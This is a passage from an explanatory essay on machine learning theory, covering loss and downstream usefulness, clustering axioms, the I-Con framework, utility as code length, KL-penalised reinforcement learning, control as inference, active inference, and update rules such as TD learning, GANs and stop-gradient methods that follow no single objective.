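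Flatness did track usefulness. A solution is flat if the loss changes little when the network's numbers change slightly. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the correct total factor is 1, and the loss is (ab − 1)². Both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 have zero loss. Raising b by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.01 in the first network and to 1 in the second, so the first is flatter. Liu and colleagues proved that gradient descent on small random batches of data tends towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss. They proved a link between flatness and usefulness only for a simplified artificial language.

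Real language models are much further from the lowest possible loss, but newer work has found similar mismatches between loss and performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's numbers towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better after further training, but in three of the five groups, some did worse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that ranking eight models by loss gave a slightly different order than ranking them by accuracy on five benchmarks, though the benchmark scores were too noisy for fine comparisons. It still recommends loss as a target, because lower loss helped overall.

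*LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that the choice of training data largely determines how training loss translates into loss on other tasks. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data performed about equally well on later tasks, despite their quite different architectures. Someone comparing two models by loss may therefore be misled more by ignoring their training data than by ignoring how they learnt from it. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) warns that a better loss needn't mean more useful representations, and notes that researchers still commonly select models by loss.

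Part of the reason is that two models with the same average log loss can have very different chances of success on individual questions. Suppose there are two questions, each with one good answer. Model A gives the good answer a probability of 0.1 on both. Model B gives it a probability of 1 on one question and 0.01 on the other. Both models have an average log loss of ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Model | Success with one attempt | Success with 20 attempts |
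|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 88% |
| B | 50.5% | 59% |

Model B is better for a user who reads one answer, and model A is better for an engineer who can check 20 answers and keep the best. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) develops a theory of this second use. Coverage measures how much probability a pretrained model gives to high-quality answers, and the paper proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success both in picking the best of many answers and in later training. It also finds that predicting the next token tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve with less data than log loss requires. This helps explain why pretraining works so well even though its loss can be a poor guide to later performance.

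### Three demands on a clustering method

Clustering means sorting data into groups without being told what the groups are. The best-known method, k-means, picks k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one and tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres. The user has to choose k. The lowest possible total falls as k rises and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster, which again amounts to copying the input.

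Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, looked for a general theory that didn't depend on any such objective. A clustering method here is any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a division into clusters. Kleinberg proposed three requirements:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible division is the result for some set of distances.
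- Consistency: if points in the same cluster move closer together, or stay where they are, and points in different clusters don't get any closer, the clusters stay the same.

No method satisfies all three. Suppose one did. By richness, some set of distances makes it put every point in a separate cluster. All of these distances are between clusters, so by consistency the result stays the same if any of them grow. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough that each distance exceeds its counterpart in the first set. The method must then separate all the points, and by scale invariance it must also do so without the multiplication. It therefore separates all points whatever the distances are, which violates richness.

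Any two of the requirements can be met together. One way is to repeatedly join the closest clusters and choose when to stop. Stopping at three clusters gives up richness, and stopping when the gaps exceed one kilometre gives up scale invariance. Stopping when the gaps exceed a tenth of the largest distance in the data gives up consistency, because moving two clusters apart can raise that limit and cause other clusters to merge.

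Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, reply that the consistency requirement is too strong. They draw six good clusters and then move them into three tight groups. The six clusters are no worse than before, but three clusters now describe the data better, so a sensible method should switch to three. They propose applying the requirements to measures of clustering quality instead of to clustering methods. Consistency then means only that such a change must not lower the quality of the original division, though the quality of another division may improve more. They prove that the three revised requirements are compatible.

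One measure that satisfies them is the relative margin. It takes one point from each cluster as the centre, divides each remaining point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. The centres are chosen to make this average as low as possible. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, split between 1 and 10, the relative margin is 0.1. For points at 0, 4, 10 and 14, split between 4 and 10, the clusters are looser and it is 0.4.

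This answers Kleinberg's theorem by restoring something to maximise, but many measures meet the requirements, and Ackerman and Ben-David offer different ones for different kinds of cluster. For example, two parallel streets might be 30 metres apart, each with ten houses at intervals of 10 metres. Dividing the houses by street gives an average squared distance of 825 from the cluster centres. Cutting across both streets halfway along gives 425, so k-means chooses the cut. Ackerman and Ben-David's "weakest link" is the longest step one has to take to get from house to house within a cluster, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower is better, and this measure favours the division by street, which scores 10/30, over the cut, which scores 30/10. A firm placing two parcel lockers should prefer the cut, while a council that resurfaces one street at a time should prefer the division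 by street.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that this is the normal situation. One can't judge a clustering without knowing why the user wants it and what they will do with it. They recommend a catalogue of the uses of clustering, with suitable ways to evaluate each, and think this more promising than a search for a method that is best in every field. On this view the utility function comes from the locker firm or the council, and no study of the distances between houses could replace it.

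### One formula for many methods

The most ambitious recent attempt to unify the field is a single formula. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, show that more than 23 methods for clustering, classification and learning representations minimise versions of

average over i of KL(p(·|i) ‖ q(·|i))

Here i is a data item, and p(j|i) is the probability of picking j as its neighbour according to some source of guidance. q(j|i) is the same probability according to the learned representation, and is typically higher when i and j have similar codes. Training adjusts the representation to make q match p.

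Different choices of p and q give different methods. If p favours points that are close together in the original data, and q favours points that are close together on a flat map, minimising the formula produces a map that keeps neighbours together. If p picks an altered copy of the same photograph, minimising the formula trains a network to give both copies similar codes. In ordinary classification, the "neighbour" of a photograph is its label.

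The formula doesn't determine which neighbours are right. For example, a photograph of a cat might have three candidate neighbours, and two representations might give them these probabilities.

| Representation | Cropped copy | Another cat | A dog | Loss if only the copy is a neighbour | Loss if both cat pictures are neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.223 | 0.570 |
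| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.164 |

The first representation is better for finding copies of a picture and the second for finding cats, though both columns use the same formula. Alshammari and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single right p for every problem, and call the choice of p and q the main source of settings to explore. If training could also adjust p, it might reach zero loss by making p and q equal and learning nothing, so p normally has to stay fixed.

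The formula fits some methods more exactly than others. PCA matches it only in the limit of an infinitely wide bell curve. Fitting k-means requires swapping p and q in the KL divergence and adding an entropy term. VICReg, a method for learning from altered copies of images, fits only without one of its terms. DINO, in which a network learns from a slowly changing copy of itself, doesn't fit. The KL divergence is also a choice, and *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores replacing it with other measures of distance.

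The formula allows researchers to transfer improvements between old methods, so it does more than relabel them. Alshammari and colleagues mixed p with a small uniform probability for every candidate, (1 − α)p + α/N, where N is the number of candidates. This allows for the chance that a supposed non-neighbour belongs to the same class. They also counted neighbours of neighbours. With the largest network they tested, their method sorted ImageNet's photographs into 1,000 clusters with an accuracy of 67.5 per cent, against 60.2 per cent for the best earlier method tested on that network. Without the changes to p, their method scored 65.7 per cent, so the changes account for a small part of the lead.

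The researchers calculated these accuracies by matching the clusters to ImageNet's human-made classes. They compared values of α in the same way and found that 0.6 to 0.8 usually worked best. Although the clustering objective uses no labels, they used labels to judge which version of it was better.

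## Utility maximisation rewritten as prediction

Towell's list turns prediction into utility maximisation. One can also do the reverse and turn a utility function into a probability model. Maximising utility then means bringing about outcomes to which the model assigns high probability.

### Utility as code length

Morse code uses one dot for the common letter "e" and four symbols for the rare "q", which keeps messages short on average. In the best possible code, an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. The average code length is therefore log loss with base-2 logarithms.

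The researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed how to turn any utility function u over a finite set of outcomes into such a code. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which acts it favours. We can therefore look for numbers a > 0 and b such that

a·u(x) + b = log₂ P(x)

where P is a probability distribution. For any a, this works if

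P(x) = 2^(a·u(x)) / Σ 2^(a·u(y))

with the sum over all outcomes y. The code length of x is then −a·u(x) − b, so whatever raises expected utility lowers expected code length.

If two outcomes have utilities 0 and 1, and a = 1, their weights are 1 and 2. Their probabilities are therefore 1/3 and 2/3, and their codes take 1.58 and 0.58 bits. An act that produces the better outcome with probability p has an expected utility of p and an expected code length of 1.58 − p bits.

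With a = 2, the probabilities would be 1/5 and 4/5, and the agent would still make the same choices. The model's probabilities therefore describe a target, not the agent's beliefs about what will happen. In the post's example, the target model gives a high probability to there being a house, so builders who turn a pile of lumber into a house shorten the description of the world in the code that matches the model.

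The restriction to a finite set matters because, as Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on johnswentworth's post, utility may have no upper limit, whereas no code is shorter than zero bits. If every paperclip adds 1 to utility, the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have an infinite sum, and no distribution P exists. The reply was to cap the number of paperclips and let the cap grow. With a cap of 10, the outcome with 10 paperclips takes about 1 bit to encode and the outcome with none takes about 11. With a cap of 1,000, they take about 991 and 1,001 bits. The difference is still 10 bits, which is all we need to compare the two outcomes. But in the limit every code is infinitely long, leaving only the original utility function with a minus sign.

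### Changing the model or changing the world

If outcomes really occur with probabilities W(x), the expected code length is the cross-entropy, −Σ W(x) log₂ P(x). A forecaster adjusts P with W fixed, while a utility maximiser does the reverse, which Leon Lang called "inverse generative modeling" in a review of johnswentworth's post.

The formula is the same, but the best choice depends on whether one is choosing the forecast or the weather. If it rains on two days in three, the best forecast is 2/3. Suppose instead that someone controls the weather and wants short messages in a fixed code that gives rain a probability of 2/3. The messages average 0.92 bits a day if they leave the weather alone and 0.58 if they make it rain every day. With a fixed code, the average length changes linearly with the chance of rain, so it is shortest when rain is either certain or impossible.

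The maximiser therefore doesn't make the world resemble the model. Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of W and the KL divergence of P from W, and only the second term measures resemblance. For the outcomes with utilities 0 and 1, in bits:

| Chance of the better outcome | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 2/3 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
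| 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

A utility maximiser that could always bring about the better outcome would do so every time, but an agent that minimised the KL divergence would do so only two times in three.

The two objectives agree when the agent can't change the entropy, and johnswentworth gives a way to arrange this by adding variables. Suppose someone rolls a die each time, and the agent can get the better outcome either on every roll or only on a roll of 1 to 4. The outcome and the roll together have an entropy of 2.58 bits in both cases. The enlarged model treats the roll as fair and independent of the outcome. The KL divergence from this model is 0.58 bits if the agent always gets the better outcome and 0.92 bits if it does so only on a roll of 1 to 4, which are the code lengths in the table. This works because getting the better outcome two times in three no longer matches the model when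 the outcome depends on the die. To use the method in general, one has to include every source of randomness that the agent could exploit.

### Reward with a penalty for change

Engineers do train some systems to match a distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then train a language model π to maximise

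E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for text y, π₀ is the original language model and β sets the price of departing from it. The solution takes two steps. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best policy is π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same optimum by calculus and describes it as the old policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

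The digit classifier from the discussion of forgetting shows the effect. Given the picture of a 4, the classifier gets a reward of 1 for answering with any even digit.

| β | "4" | "8" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 58.5% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 78.6% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | under 0.01% |

"4" stays four times as likely as "8", because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. If "8" earned 1.01 instead, a pure reward maximiser would answer "8" every time. With β = 0.25, "4" would still be 3.84 times as likely as "8".

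If the original policy is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The KL minimiser in the two-outcome example therefore maximises utility plus entropy. Getting the better outcome two times in three scores about 1.58 (0.67 for utility plus 0.92 for entropy), while always getting it scores 1. This objective isn't expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. One can move the penalty into the reward, but the reward then depends on the policy, like the one that turned supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning.

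In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes's rule, with the old policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They argue that pure reward maximisation makes a language model collapse onto a few outputs, while other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. Calling the method reinforcement learning is therefore "just a redescription". Their view also covers methods that need no training. For example, drawing digits from the original network and discarding the odd ones gives the same 80–20 split that training approaches as β shrinks.

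Later work supports their claim about collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that outputs keep getting less varied without a KL term, and that adding the term preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. But the reward still determines which distribution the model should match, so it is more than a redescription of the prediction task. And in Chen and colleagues' study of forgetting, removing the KL penalty rarely mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty accounts for the method's success.

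The penalty also has a more ordinary purpose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains that it keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Further away, high scores may just come from the reward model's errors. A perfect reward would remove this reason, but Korbak and colleagues would still want the penalty, because they don't want a model that only ever writes the single best text.

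A model may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested tiny language models that choose each token by looking only at the previous one. With β = 0.02, training made 99.6 per cent of their outputs valid, on average over eight starting models. But the KL divergence from the target to the trained model was 5.86, while another model of the same kind had a divergence of 0.95 with only 43 per cent of its outputs valid. This happens because training with reward minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which mainly penalises producing outputs that are improbable under the target, not omitting probable ones.

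### Inferring actions from success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, applies the same idea to sequences of actions, an approach known as control as inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, which is "yes" with probability exp(reward). Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, so the highest reward can be subtracted from each one. The planner then infers which actions the agent probably took, given that every step came out "yes".

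If the environment is deterministic and all actions are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Choosing actions with these probabilities maximises expected reward plus entropy. Dividing the rewards by a temperature and letting the temperature fall towards zero recovers ordinary reinforcement learning.

This equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a hiker can take a long path with a reward of −1 or an old bridge that is equally likely to hold, for a reward of 0, or to collapse, for a reward of −100. The probability of "yes" is e⁻¹ = 0.37 for the path and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰⁰ = 0.50 for the bridge. Given a "yes", the probability that the hiker took the bridge is 0.50/0.87, or 58 per cent, although the bridge's expected reward is −50. If the hiker took the bridge and the answer is "yes", the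 bridge must have held, so the inference changes the probability of a collapse as well as the probability of each action.

Levine fixes this by looking for the closest distribution in which only the policy may change and the world's true probabilities stay fixed. The bridge then counts as −50, and the hiker almost never takes it. This restores the objective of reward plus entropy, but only because the planner now separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't, which conditioning on success doesn't do.

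*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that the method also ignores what the agent doesn't know. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, a second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and all the others give slightly less than 1. The agent doesn't know which reward the second action gives. If both are equally likely and many rounds remain, the agent should try it once. Compared with taking the first action, it loses 3 once if the reward is −2, but gains 1 in every later round if the reward is 2.

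Control as inference scores the second action by its average reward, which is 0. With 1,000 actions and a temperature of 1, it picks that action about once in 2,700 rounds, yet the probability that the second action is the best one is 50 per cent. The "posterior" in this framework is therefore not the agent's probability that an action is best. Thompson sampling, an older method, chooses each action with the probability that it is best, so it would try the second action in half of all rounds until the results showed whether that action was best. O'Donoghue and colleagues also show that the framework provably performs well with a small change to account for this uncertainty.

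### Active inference

Active inference, a theory in neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between an agent's model and what it observes. The agent can revise the model or change the world. Preferences enter as a probability distribution over observations, and Friston often builds it from a utility function in the same way as P above. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which is roughly

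expected code length under the preferences − expected information gain

As mattmacdermott noted in a comment, the first term is johnswentworth's quantity. Without the second term, the agent is an expected-utility maximiser.

The information term can change what the agent does. On the cloudy and clear mornings described earlier, looking at the sky provides 0.10 nats of information about rain on average. A utility maximiser who is staying in all day has no use for that information, but an agent minimising expected free energy still has a reason to look. Utility maximisers do explore if the information will help them later, as the agent searching for a function's lowest value did.

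Lang's review raises a well-known puzzle about theories of this kind. If people only want to predict what they observe, why don't they sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens? The table of code lengths contains the usual answer. Always getting the worse outcome is perfectly predictable, with an entropy of 0, but it has the longest code. Sitting in a dark room is equally predictable, but it is improbable under a model in which the agent eats and meets friends. This answer builds the agent's wishes into the model, and Lang wasn't sure whether to accept it.

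In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) add a separate distribution of desired observations to Bayesian inference, because inference by itself "contains no notion of reward or goals". They distinguish agents that minimise cross-entropy with this distribution, which are utility maximisers, from agents that minimise KL divergence from it. The second objective favours varied observations, and they show that it therefore contains a term for information gain.

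They suggest it may also explain an odd habit. When one option wins 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time. They then win 82 per cent of the time, instead of the 90 per cent they would get by always choosing the first. Someone who minimised KL divergence could behave like this, but only if their desired distribution had those proportions. The rewards alone don't determine that distribution because, as with *a* in the two-outcome example, many different distributions represent the same preferences.

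Expected free energy matches neither objective exactly. Millidge and colleagues show that it bounds either of them only under certain conditions, which can stop holding as the agent learns. The thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that control as inference follows from ordinary approximate inference but has no term for seeking information. Expected free energy has such a term but isn't a bound on the expected model evidence, the quantity one would expect it to approximate. Treating action as inference therefore doesn't by itself explain curiosity.

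### One equation with three terms

Hu and Xing (2023), in *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning*, propose a single objective that covers both prediction and reward. Training minimises

−α H(q) + β D(q, p) − E_q[f]

Here p is the model to be trained, and q is an auxiliary distribution called the "teacher". The first term rewards uncertainty in q, measured by its entropy H. The second penalises the distance D between q and p. The third rewards q for giving high probability to items that score well on the "experience function" f, which can encode data, rules or rewards.

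If D is the cross-entropy, training alternates between two steps. The teacher becomes proportional to exp((β ln p + f)/α), and the model then learns to predict samples from the teacher. Different choices give familiar methods:

| Method | Experience function f | α | β | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | log frequency in the data | 1 | near 0 | the data |
| Unsupervised maximum likelihood | log frequency of the inputs | 1 | 1 | the inputs, with hidden parts filled in by the model |
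| Policy gradient | log of expected future reward | 1 | 1 | model × expected reward |
| Control as inference | expected future reward | ρ | ρ | model × exp(expected reward/ρ) |

Suppose a policy chooses acts A and B with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their expected future rewards are 1 and 2. The policy-gradient teacher has weights of 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 2, so it chooses B 18 per cent of the time. With ρ = 1, the control-as-inference teacher chooses B 23 per cent of the time, so both teachers move the policy towards B.

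Changing D gives further methods. With the supervised settings and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as D, the equation yields generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data that another can't distinguish from real examples.

These translations depend largely on the choice of the experience function, f. In supervised learning, f is the logarithm of the data's frequencies, and the teacher's exponential turns it back into those frequencies. For policy gradient, f depends on the policy being trained, so it isn't a fixed utility function, and the logarithm in f requires positive rewards. Hu and Xing also let f change over time, for example when tasks arrive one after another. The equation then describes one step in a larger loop, not an objective for the whole process.

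The common form does make some similarities easier to see. In active learning, a program asks people to label the examples it expects to be most informative. In the equation, the program's measure of informativeness adds to f just as a curiosity reward does in reinforcement learning, and researchers have used one as the other.

### What the two-way translation shows

If prediction and utility maximisation can each be rewritten as the other, that alone is no reason to regard either as more fundamental. Both use the same cross-entropy, but they differ in which of its two distributions the system can change. This depends on the system and its surroundings, and the formula doesn't specify it.

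johnswentworth hopes that code lengths will give utilities a meaning beyond a ranking of preferences. A commenter, localdeity, doubted that they measure anything people care about. Imagine someone who dislikes a random quarter of all possible states of the world. Confining the world to the other three quarters saves only 0.42 bits, however terrible the disliked states are. The reply was that this is as it should be, because utilities have no absolute size and a person with so large a target is easy to satisfy.

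But bits don't measure difficulty either. localdeity described a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows down the possible arrangements as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more work. According to johnswentworth, the calculation should include the energy used, which could have shortened the description of something else. That may fix the measure, but only for someone who already knows what else the energy could have achieved.

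The equivalence also doesn't show what is inside a system. johnswentworth explained to another commenter that P is not the optimiser's own model of the world, and that there need not be a distinct optimiser. He was aiming to prove a stronger theorem, that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. In the comments, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof and noted that johnswentworth did not yet have one.

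## Learning rules that follow no single objective

Supervised learning lowers a training loss, though this may differ from the loss that matters. Some widely used learning methods have no single quantity that training lowers or raises, so they are counterexamples to the claim that every learning algorithm works by raising an expected quantity. A short calculation can show that a method has no such quantity.

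Suppose a program has two adjustable numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and its learning rule changes them by amounts F₁ and F₂, which depend on their current values. If the rule follows the slope of a smooth function J, then F₁ and F₂ are the derivatives of J with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. Differentiating F₁ by θ₂ must give the same result as differentiating F₂ by θ₁, because both are the mixed second derivative of J, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. If the results differ, the rule doesn't follow the slope of any smooth function.

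### Estimates that learn from other estimates

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each state under a given policy. In the linear version, a list of numbers φ(s) describes each state s, and the estimate V(s) is the weighted sum θ·φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r, the weights change by

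α [r + γ θ·φ(s′) − θ·φ(s)] φ(s)

where α is the step size. The bracket compares the estimate for s with the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′, so the rule corrects one guess by means of another.

Suppose a tram runs one way round a loop with stops A, B and C, and each stop has its own weight, which is then simply its estimate. Apart from a constant factor, the average updates are

F_A = r_A + γV_B − V_A

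F_B = r_B + γV_C − V_B

F_C = r_C + γV_A − V_C

The derivative of F_A with respect to V_B is γ, but the derivative of F_B with respect to V_A is 0. TD learning therefore isn't gradient descent on any function here, even though the example has no randomness and the estimates converge to the right values.

*Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning* (Lee and He, 2019) explains the discrepancy by comparing TD learning with minimising the average squared mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The slope of that loss has one term for the effect of the weights on V(s) and another for their effect on V(s′), and TD learning leaves out the second. Including it would require two independent samples of what follows the same state, which an agent that passes through each state once can rarely get.

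There is a partial reply on behalf of optimisation. Write e(s) for the difference between the current estimate and the one at which TD learning settles. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, consider the function

f = (1 − γ) × average of e(s)² + γ × ½ × average of (e(s′) − e(s))²

This function is quadratic. In the tram example it is eᵀAe, where A is a symmetric matrix. The average TD update is −Be, where B is a different matrix, and Liu and Olshevsky call this update a splitting of the gradient because B + Bᵀ = 2A. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the only error is that V_A is 1 too high. TD learning lowers V_A by 1 unit and raises V_C by 0.9, since C comes just before A. Steepest descent on f, on the same scale, lowers V_A by 1 and raises both V_B and V_C by 0.45. The two directions differ but make equal progress towards the right answer, and Liu and Olshevsky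 proved that this always holds in the linear case. Proofs that gradient descent converges therefore apply to TD learning almost unchanged.

If the tram instead goes in either direction with equal probability, F_A contains γ(V_B + V_C)/2, and the derivatives that differed are now both γ/2. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, had already proved that the average TD update is exactly a gradient when, as here, every move is as common as its reverse in the long run. This holds even when a neural network makes the estimates. Ollivier calls the condition quite restrictive, because it means the agent must be able to undo any move.

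These results also assume that the learner updates each state as often as the policy visits it. Suppose two states have estimates of w and 2w, all rewards are 0, and the learner only updates on moves from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, w changes by α(1.8w − w) = 0.8αw each time. The correct answer is w = 0, but any error grows without limit. This rule still follows the slope of a function, as every continuous rule with a single weight does, but it climbs 0.4w², which is lowest at the correct answer. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that reversibility prevents such divergence if the discount factor is low enough for the mismatch between how often the learner updates each state and how often the policy visits it.

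With neural networks, the guarantees are weaker still. A common precaution is to compute V(s′) with an older copy of the network and update the copy only occasionally. Between updates, training is ordinary regression towards a fixed target, but each update moves the target. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, proved that an idealised, extremely wide two-layer network converges if its pull towards the best fit for the current target outweighs the target's movement. For the proof, they had to add noise and a penalty on large weights, both of which bias the final estimates.

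TD learning makes more sense as a way of solving an equation. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a full-sized step replaces the estimates V with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the program can represent any set of estimates, each such step multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The process stops when the two sides of the equation are equal, whether or not that point maximises anything.

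### A policy gradient that isn't a gradient

When a policy-gradient method's objective is the discounted sum of rewards, the correct update multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Many implementations leave this factor of γᵗ out. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

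In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice twice in a row. Separate parameters control the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of choosing correctly, and the discounted objective is γp₁p₂. If p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives of these probabilities with respect to their own parameters, the usual update is γp₁′p₂ for the first parameter and p₁p₂′ for the second. Differentiating each update with respect to the other parameter gives γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ unless γ = 1.

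Another example from Nota and Thomas shows that this omission can matter. One parameter controls two successive choices, and γ = 0, so only immediate rewards count. On the first choice, the good option gives 2 more reward than the bad one. On the second, it gives 4 less immediately but 200 more a step later. The true discounted gradient depends only on the first choice, so it favours the good option. The usual update adds the two immediate differences, 2 − 4 = −2, and pushes the agent towards the bad option every time. The total reward approaches −99 instead of 99, and the policy is the worst possible by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. The example is contrived, but the omission is common. Nota and Thomas examined eight papers on popular algorithms, including PPO, and only one acknowledged it.

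### Two networks with opposed objectives

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), engineers train a generator to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. Each network has its own objective, and there is no single objective for the pair.

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, reduce the difficulty to two numbers. One player controls x and tries to lower f(x, y) = xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y, so with a step size of 0.1 both players move at once to

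x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x

From (1, 0) the players go to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). Every step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. After 63 steps they have gone once around the origin and are 37 per cent further from it than when they started. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter, and in the limit of infinitely small steps they go round in a circle forever.

The cross derivatives are −1 and 1, so no function has this slope. The circle also rules out any quantity that depends on x and y and keeps rising along the way, because it would have to end higher than it began even though the players return to the same x and y.

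Engineers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. In this game it is (0, 0). In a GAN's ideal equilibrium, the generator's pictures have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than answer "50 per cent" every time. The generator would score better on its own objective against a discriminator that mistook its pictures for real ones, so the equilibrium isn't the best outcome for that objective. There is also no single number that tracks progress. Letcher and colleagues note that neither network's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the pictures.

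"The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games" separates the derivatives of any such rule into a symmetric part, which behaves like ordinary gradient descent, and an antisymmetric part, which causes rotation. The TD update for the one-way tram has both parts, and the symmetric part is strong enough to make the estimates converge. The game xy has only the antisymmetric part. The paper adds a correction to the update, which in this game points straight at the origin. On artificial data with 16 clusters, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the corrected rule converged quickly. The correction helps the players find an equilibrium, but it doesn't give them a shared objective.

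### Training with part of the gradient blocked

BYOL and SimSiam, two methods for learning from unlabelled pictures, make two altered copies of each picture and turn both into codes. A small network called the predictor predicts the second code from the first. The loss as written is the squared error of this prediction, which can be zero if every picture gets the same code. This useless solution is called collapse.

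To avoid this, SimSiam calculates the slope as if the second code were a fixed target, although the same network produced both codes. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. BYOL computes its target using a slowly changing average of the network's past settings, and also treats that target as fixed.

A version with two adjustable numbers shows what the blocking does. Let the copies be numbers u and v, each with an average square of 1 and with an average product of 0.8. The code is a times the input, and the predictor multiplies it by b. The loss is half the average of (bau − av)², plus a small penalty of 0.05(a² + b²). Gradient descent and the blocked rule both change b at the rate a²(0.8 − b) − 0.1b, but they change a at different rates:

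- full gradient: −a(b² − 1.6b + 1.1)
- blocked gradient: −a(b² − 0.8b + 0.1)

The first bracket is positive for every b, so ordinary gradient descent always shrinks a towards zero, and all the codes become 0. The second bracket is negative when b is between 0.155 and 0.645, so the blocked rule makes a grow in that range. If a and b both start at 0.2, the blocked rule takes them to 0.645, where they stay, and the written loss rises from 0.018 to 0.121. The cross derivatives differ by 0.8a, so the blocked rule isn't gradient descent on any other function.

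Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that under mild conditions neither method follows the gradient of any smooth function, as BYOL's creators had conjectured. When the networks are linear, minimising the written loss always leads to collapse, while the useful resting points of the blocked rules are generally stable. However, a run must get close enough to one of these points to settle there. In the example above, a and b collapse despite the blocking if both start at 0.1. In the paper's 10,000 simulations with inputs of a single number, the SimSiam rule reached a useful solution 82.0 per cent of the time and the BYOL rule 92.8 per cent, and the other runs collapsed.

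The blocking isn't enough by itself either. Removing the predictor amounts to fixing b at 1, and a then shrinks at the rate 0.3a even under the blocked rule. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) notes that the real BYOL and SimSiam also collapse without their predictors, but finds that choosing the blocked side differently can prevent this.

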